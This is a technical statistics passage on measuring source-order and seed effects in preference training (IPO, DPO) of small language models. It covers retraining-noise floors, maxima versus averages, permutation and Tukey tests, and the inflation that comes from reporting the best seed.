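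Tamine and colleagues needed these measures to test their shortcut of adding the changes from single-source policies, which they also used to score their fixed pool of answers. In theory, training on one source changes each preference gap by a fixed amount, whatever the policy learned before. If one source raises a gap by 2 and another lowers it by 0.5, training on both raises it by 1.5 in either order. The theory assumes that each stage of training reaches the exact minimum of its loss, which real training doesn't do.

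The experiments checked two consequences of the theory by measuring two discrepancies. The order discrepancy is the distance between two policies trained on the same sources in different orders. The reconstruction discrepancy is the distance between a policy trained on several sources in turn and the gaps obtained by adding up the single-source changes. The experiments covered four small models (SmolLM-135M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini) and combinations of three, six and nine sources, always with the same 512 held-out examples. Each combination was trained in three orders, which gives 36 discrepancies of each kind. Training in one of the orders with three seeds gave an estimate of the floor for each model and combination.

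The main experiments used identity preference optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO. The IPO loss on a pair is smallest when β(g − g_ref) = 1/2, so with β = 0.1 the target gap is 5 higher than the reference model's. Every order and reconstruction discrepancy stayed within twice its floor. DPO runs on the two smallest models showed the same general pattern.

The floor fits the order comparisons reasonably well, although it comes from only one of the three orders and the others may be noisier. It fits the reconstruction less well, because adding up nine single-source policies also adds up their noise. If each has independent noise of size u on an example, the total has noise of size 3u. A matching floor would require retraining the single-source policies. The three reconstruction discrepancies for a combination share one reconstruction, so they aren't independent checks.

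### What changed from the earlier version

An earlier version of the paper measured the effect of order in a different way.

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Sources per policy | Two | Three, six or nine |
| Method | DPO | IPO, with DPO as a check |
| Models | Two | Four |
| Absolute value of the gap difference | After averaging over examples | On each example, before averaging |
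| Yardstick | Distance from the untrained base policy | Distance between repeated runs |
| Summary | Average ratio over five pairs of sources, with the largest in brackets | Every discrepancy shown against its floor |

Suppose reversing the order raises the gap by 3 on half the examples and lowers it by 3 on the other half. The current discrepancy is 3, but the earlier measure is zero because the changes cancel before the researchers take the absolute value. The earlier measure can never be larger than the current one.

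The two SimPO runs in *CaveBench* show the same effect in accuracies. The runs had equal overall scores but differed by 0.5 to 2 points on five of the six question lengths. Their average absolute difference over the six lengths was 1.0 point. The two KTO runs differed by 2.5 points overall, and their average absolute difference over the six lengths was 3.2 points.

Cancellation probably made the order effects in the earlier version look smaller. Training tends to raise most gaps, so its effect remains after averaging, while the effects of order may point in both directions and cancel. For SmolLM, the effect of order on the average gap was 1.4% of the effect of training, compared with 10.1% on a measure that takes absolute differences in log-probability token by token. For Qwen, the two figures were 14.8% and 66.0%. The token measure covers only the preferred answers, though, so comparing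 the two measures isn't a clean test of this explanation.

The change of baseline is the bigger improvement. A ratio below 1 used to mean that reversing the order changed the policy less than training did, which could be true even if order mattered a great deal. Tamine and colleagues had already computed distances between seeds for the earlier version, but they left them out of the reported ratios.

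### Why identical procedures don't give zero

Suppose that the gap on each example varies between runs according to a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so for two runs of the same procedure

expected d = √(2/π) × √2 × s = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s.

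Adding examples or pairs of runs gives a more precise estimate of this level but doesn't lower it. To lower it, researchers can average each method's gap on every example over R runs before computing d between the two sets of averages. The noise in each average is then s/√R, and the expected distance shrinks by the same factor.

| Runs per method | Average of the distances | Distance between average gaps |
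|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13s | 1.13s |
| 3 | 1.13s | 0.65s |
| 5 | 1.13s | 0.50s |
| 10 | 1.13s | 0.36s |

The average distance is useful for estimating how different two policies will be if someone trains one with each method, while the distance between average gaps is useful for estimating how different the methods are after averaging out the variation between runs. With enough runs, the distance between average gaps approaches zero for identical methods.

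Dividing a gap averaged over three seeds by an ordinary retraining floor gives a misleading ratio. Two identical methods will have a ratio of 0.58, so they would seem more alike than two runs of either one. A real shift of 1.05s on every example would give a ratio of 1, which a reader would take to mean that the methods differ no more than repeated runs do.

The matching floor is the distance between two three-run averages of the same method. Measuring it directly takes six runs, but under the normal assumption it equals the ordinary floor divided by √3.

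### How large a shift a ratio allows

Now suppose that method B raises every gap by a constant δ relative to method A, with the same run noise in both. For one run of each method,

expected d = (2s/√π) × e^(−δ²/4s²) + δ × [2Φ(δ/(√2 × s)) − 1],

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table divides this by the floor of 1.13s. In the last column, both the discrepancy and the floor use gaps averaged over three runs.

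| True shift on every example | Ratio, single runs | Ratio, gaps averaged over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5s | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| s | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| 2s | 1.86 | 3.08 |
| 3s | 2.67 | 4.61 |

A shift as large as the run noise, s, raises the single-run ratio by only about a quarter, because random differences already account for most of the distance. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a shift of about 2.2s. The main result of Tamine and colleagues, that every discrepancy was within twice the floor, is therefore consistent with order effects about twice as large as the noise of a single run. It supports their more modest description of the discrepancies as "of the same order" as retraining variability, but it doesn't show that source order has no effect.

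Subtracting the floor from the discrepancy doesn't recover the shift. With a true shift δ equal to s, the discrepancy is 1.40s, so the subtraction leaves only 0.27s. Subtracting expected squared differences does recover the squared shift, because they are δ² + 2s² for the two runs being compared and 2s² for repeated runs. If the shift varies across examples, this subtraction gives the average squared shift.

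Reporting the average signed difference is also useful. If run noise is independent across 512 examples, this average has a standard error of about 0.06s, so a uniform shift of s would be obvious. It would miss shifts that raise some gaps and lower others. The earlier version's measure, the absolute value of this average, has the same strength and weakness. Researchers who have stored the gaps can report all three measures without further training.

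### The largest of several pairs

Some papers report the largest difference between any two runs instead of the average difference. The scores of the three Greek-reasoning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos differ by 7.5, 0.2 and 7.7 points, so the average difference is 5.1 and the largest is 7.7. With three scores, the largest difference is always 1.5 times the average, because the two smaller differences add up to it. The ratio grows with more policies. The table gives expected values for normally distributed scores from equally good policies.

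| Policies | Pairs | Largest difference, in standard deviations | Largest divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a 6.3-point effect, which is smaller than the largest difference between their runs but larger than the average difference. Whether it looks bigger than the noise therefore depends on which statistic is used. They compared it with the largest difference, which was safer because the effect was itself the largest of several, but neither comparison is a formal test.

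The range also depends on the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the average range would be about 7.4 points for three runs and 13.5 for ten, so ranges from papers with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Summaries of the same runs can also differ within a paper. In their study of political opinions, Liu and colleagues shade the range over three seeds in a figure but give standard deviations in a table. The shaded bands should be about 1.7 times as wide as the standard deviations.

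Taking the maximum may matter much less for a discrepancy d, because d is already an average over examples. If the run noise on 512 examples is independent, each pair of identical policies has a d very close to 1.13s. The largest of three such discrepancies is typically only 2% or 3% above their average, and the largest of 45 about 7% above it. If a run instead shifts all its gaps by the same amount, d behaves like the difference between two single scores, and the factors of 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 apply in full.

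Training noise probably lies between these extremes. Wang points out that sampling seeds affect each question independently, whereas a training seed can affect many at once. Checkpoint selection could add to this shared effect. Tamine and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each stage, so repeated runs may have stopped after different amounts of training, and a policy that trained for longer will tend to have larger gaps on most examples.

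The pairwise distances used to compute a floor can indicate which case applies. Three nearly equal distances suggest independent noise. If the largest is close to the sum of the other two, the runs probably differ by a shift that affects most examples.

This also determines how reliable a floor estimated from three runs is. If the noise is independent, three runs and 512 examples are plenty. If it is fully shared, the estimated floor has a standard deviation of about half its value, and roughly a fifth of the discrepancies between identical procedures would be more than twice the estimate. None of the 36 order discrepancies exceeded twice the estimated floor, which suggests that the noise in those experiments was not mostly shared.

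### Averaging before or after taking the maximum

Researchers with several seeds and several comparisons have to decide whether to average over seeds before or after taking the largest pair. Suppose a team trains policies in three source orders with each of three seeds and finds these discrepancies.

| Orders compared | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
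| 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Largest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |

The average of the largest values is 0.9, but no pair of orders has an average above 0.7. In general, if d_kr is the discrepancy for comparison k with seed r,

average over r of (max over k of d_kr) ≥ max over k of (average over r of d_kr).

For each seed, the largest discrepancy is at least as large as the discrepancy for any given pair of orders. Averaging the largest discrepancy over seeds therefore gives a value at least as large as the highest average for any single pair. The two values are equal only if the same pair has the largest discrepancy, or ties for it, with every seed.

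Taking the maximum first selects a pair separately for each seed, partly by chance, so the result includes that noise. A team should average over seeds first if it is looking for the order that causes the most trouble, and take the maximum first if it wants to know how far apart the policies from a typical batch of three runs will be. The team should state in the paper which it did.

### Matching the floor, and testing the maximum

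The simplest remedy is to compute the same statistic for the floor. If the reported value is the largest of three distances between orders, the floor should be the largest of three distances between repeated runs. The pattern of comparisons also has to match, because a single unusual policy affects two of the three distances among three policies but could affect all three distances between one common policy and three others.

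Tukey's range test does this for single scores, such as accuracies or win rates. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest method averages by the standard error of one average:

q = (highest average − lowest average) / (s_p / √R),

where s_p is the standard deviation between runs, pooled over the methods. Statistical tables show how large q tends to be when all the methods are equally good. The critical value rises with the number of methods, so researchers can apply it to the largest difference, or to any other pair they notice afterwards, without a further correction.

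Li's corrected GSM8K runs cover five methods with three seeds each. The pooled standard deviation is 1.46 points and the critical value of q at the 5% level is 4.65, so two averages must differ by 3.9 points to be significantly different under Tukey's test. SimPO is significantly worse than every other method, and supervised fine-tuning is significantly better than DPO. A t-test that didn't correct for the number of comparisons would require only 2.7 points, so it would also find IPO's lead over DPO and supervised fine-tuning's lead over KTO significant, both about 3.2 points. Tukey's test assumes that scores vary equally between runs in every method, which is doubtful here because KTO's scores varied about eight times as much as IPO's.

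Discrepancies don't fit this test, because they are distances and several of them share a run, but a permutation test works. The researcher takes the gaps from all the runs, shuffles the labels showing which method produced each run, and recomputes the complete statistic, including any maximum. The p-value is the share of labelings that give a result at least as large as the observed one.

Three runs per method are too few for this test when there are only two methods. Six runs can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. With four runs per method, there are 35 ways and the lowest possible p-value is 0.03. With five, it is 0.008.

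A paper can also show the distance for every pair of policies. Twelve policies have 66 pairs, which fit in a small grid where readers can see whether one collapsed run is responsible for every large value.

### When the maximum is the right number

The maximum suits a claim about the worst case. Suppose eight source orders each give a discrepancy of 0.6 and a ninth gives 3.0. The average is 0.87, which looks small, but someone who happens to choose the ninth order will get a very different policy. The theory that Tamine and colleagues tested implies that every order gives the same policy, so even one order with a large discrepancy would count against it.

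The largest value among the tested orders is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Tamine and colleagues tested three orders each for three, six and nine sources, which have 6, 720 and 362,880 possible orders respectively. They included a full reversal, which seems likely to have a large effect but isn't guaranteed to have the largest. Checking a safety requirement that no order should change a policy by more than some limit would take a deliberate search for bad orders.

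### Sequential and pooled training

Tamine and colleagues also compared sequential training, which goes through the sources one at a time, with the usual pooled training, which mixes them in one run. Their theory doesn't predict that the two will agree. They trained SmolLM with IPO, using three seeds for pooled training and three for each of three source orders in sequential training.

| Sources | Largest distance, sequential to pooled | Largest floor | Ratio | Ranking disagreement |
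|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 1.28 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 3.0% |

The numerator of each ratio is the largest value over the three orders. The denominator is the largest of four floors, one for pooled training and one for each order, so the two maxima can come from different policies. Suppose the floor for pooled training is 0.50. The denominator is then at least 0.50, even if the numerator comes from an order with a lower floor. The matched floor for two procedures with floors f₁ and f₂ is √((f₁² + f₂²)/2), assuming normal noise.

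| Source order | Its own floor | Distance to pooled | Matched floor | Matched ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The largest distance divided by the largest floor is 0.73/0.90, or 0.81. By that ratio, sequential and pooled training appear not to differ, even though order 1 differs from pooled training by 1.4 times the matched floor. Both maxima come from the noise in order 3. Floors this unequal are plausible, since Liu and colleagues found that, for one model, the variation between seeds was more than three times as large under one training procedure as under another.

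The largest floor is never below the matched floor, so using it can only lower the ratio, whereas using the largest distance instead of that of a typical order can only raise it. Telling which effect is stronger requires the individual values. The published ratios are above 1 even with the largest floor as the denominator, so some real difference between the procedures is likely. Tamine and colleagues describe sequential training as "measurably distinct" from pooled training.

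In the constant-shift model, ratios of 1.20, 1.28 and 1.43 correspond to shifts of about 0.9s, 1.1s and 1.4s. The procedures would then differ by about as much as the noise of a single run, and by more when there are more sources. These estimates assume that the numerator averages distances between single runs, but the paper doesn't specify how the three seeds enter the numerator. If the team averaged the gaps over seeds first, the same ratios would correspond to shifts of 1.3s to 1.6s.

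A permutation test could show whether the ratios are larger than chance would produce. There are 61,600 ways to divide the 12 runs for each combination into one pooled group and three order groups, so a few thousand random relabelings would be enough, with no need to train another policy. The test would show whether the four procedures differ at all, but a large ratio could also come from one unusual order.

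The ranking disagreement is the share of examples on which the two procedures prefer different answers. It couldn't be 1.3% for a single pair of policies and 512 examples, because six examples are 1.2% and seven are 1.4%. The ranking disagreement column therefore seems to contain averages over several pairs, while the column next to it contains maxima.

The disagreement mostly restates the discrepancy on another scale, so its small size is not reassuring. A change in the gap reverses a ranking only if the change is larger than the original gap. The disagreement divided by the discrepancy is about 2% in all three rows, which is what we would expect if about 2% of the examples have gaps in any one-unit interval near zero. By this estimate, two runs of the same procedure, with a discrepancy of 0.60 to 0.90, would disagree on 1% to 2% of the examples. Most of the reported disagreement could therefore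 occur without any change of procedure. The paper gives no floor for ranking disagreement, although the same runs would provide one.

### What the best seed adds

Reporting only the best of several runs also takes a maximum. The table shows how far the best run lies above the average if a method's scores are normally distributed. The third column uses a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the value for DPO in Li's five-seed comparison.

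| Seeds tried | Expected gain, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 2.3 points | Measured gain in AUC, random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.9 | |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.7 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 4.5 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.8 | 0.026 |

The last column comes from *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which measured the effect on 1,965 tabular datasets. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and a random forest combines many randomized decision trees. The measurements closely match the normal formula with a standard deviation of about 0.01. For logistic regression, the gain was zero with any number of seeds, because its training always reaches the same solution. These classifiers aren't language models, but the gain depends only on how much the runs vary.

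Reporting the best of five seeds for both methods still favors the less stable one. With standard deviations of 4 and 2 points across seeds, the less stable method's best run would lead by 2.3 points on average even if both methods had the same mean score.

The gain comes partly from real differences in quality between trained policies and partly from luck on the test examples. Suppose the true quality of runs has a standard deviation of 2.5 points and measurement adds an independent error of 2 points. The best-scoring of five runs will appear 3.7 points above average, but 2.3 points of that will remain on new examples. As with checkpoints, developers can choose a seed using one set of examples and report its score on another.

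*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared ways of choosing a seed for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss instead of the median seed reduced test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median reduction of 0.003. The best seed on the test set often had a much lower loss than the chosen one, but it could only be identified from the test results. The difference between the best probe design and a simple one was 0.039, about five times the average reduction from choosing the seed by validation loss.

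A seed that works well in one experiment is not generally better than other seeds. Zhou and colleagues tested the common belief that seed 42 does better than others and found no seed that was consistently best across their tasks. A method may still score higher with the seed its developers used while designing it, because they kept the changes that improved its score with that seed.

One favourable seed can even reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines models that learn from their own answers, including a method that trains the model on the answer it gives most often. With seed 0, the model learned to solve 20 of 175 problems that it had failed and lost the ability to solve 11 others. With the other two seeds, it learned 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24, respectively. The paper reports the spread instead of a pooled p-value, on the grounds that three seeds are too few to pool.

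*LODESTAR* (2026), which describes a system for choosing among answers to questions about retrieved documents, uses the median of three runs for its detailed tests. The average gain over its baseline was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reporting the best run would have raised it to 0.024. For comparison, the paper reports that repeating a run with the same seed changed the score by 0.001, and that the standard deviation between seeds was 0.005.

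*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports results for seed 42, which its developers used while designing their preference-training method, separately from those for three new seeds. On the three new seeds alone, the method beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, an average of 3.07.
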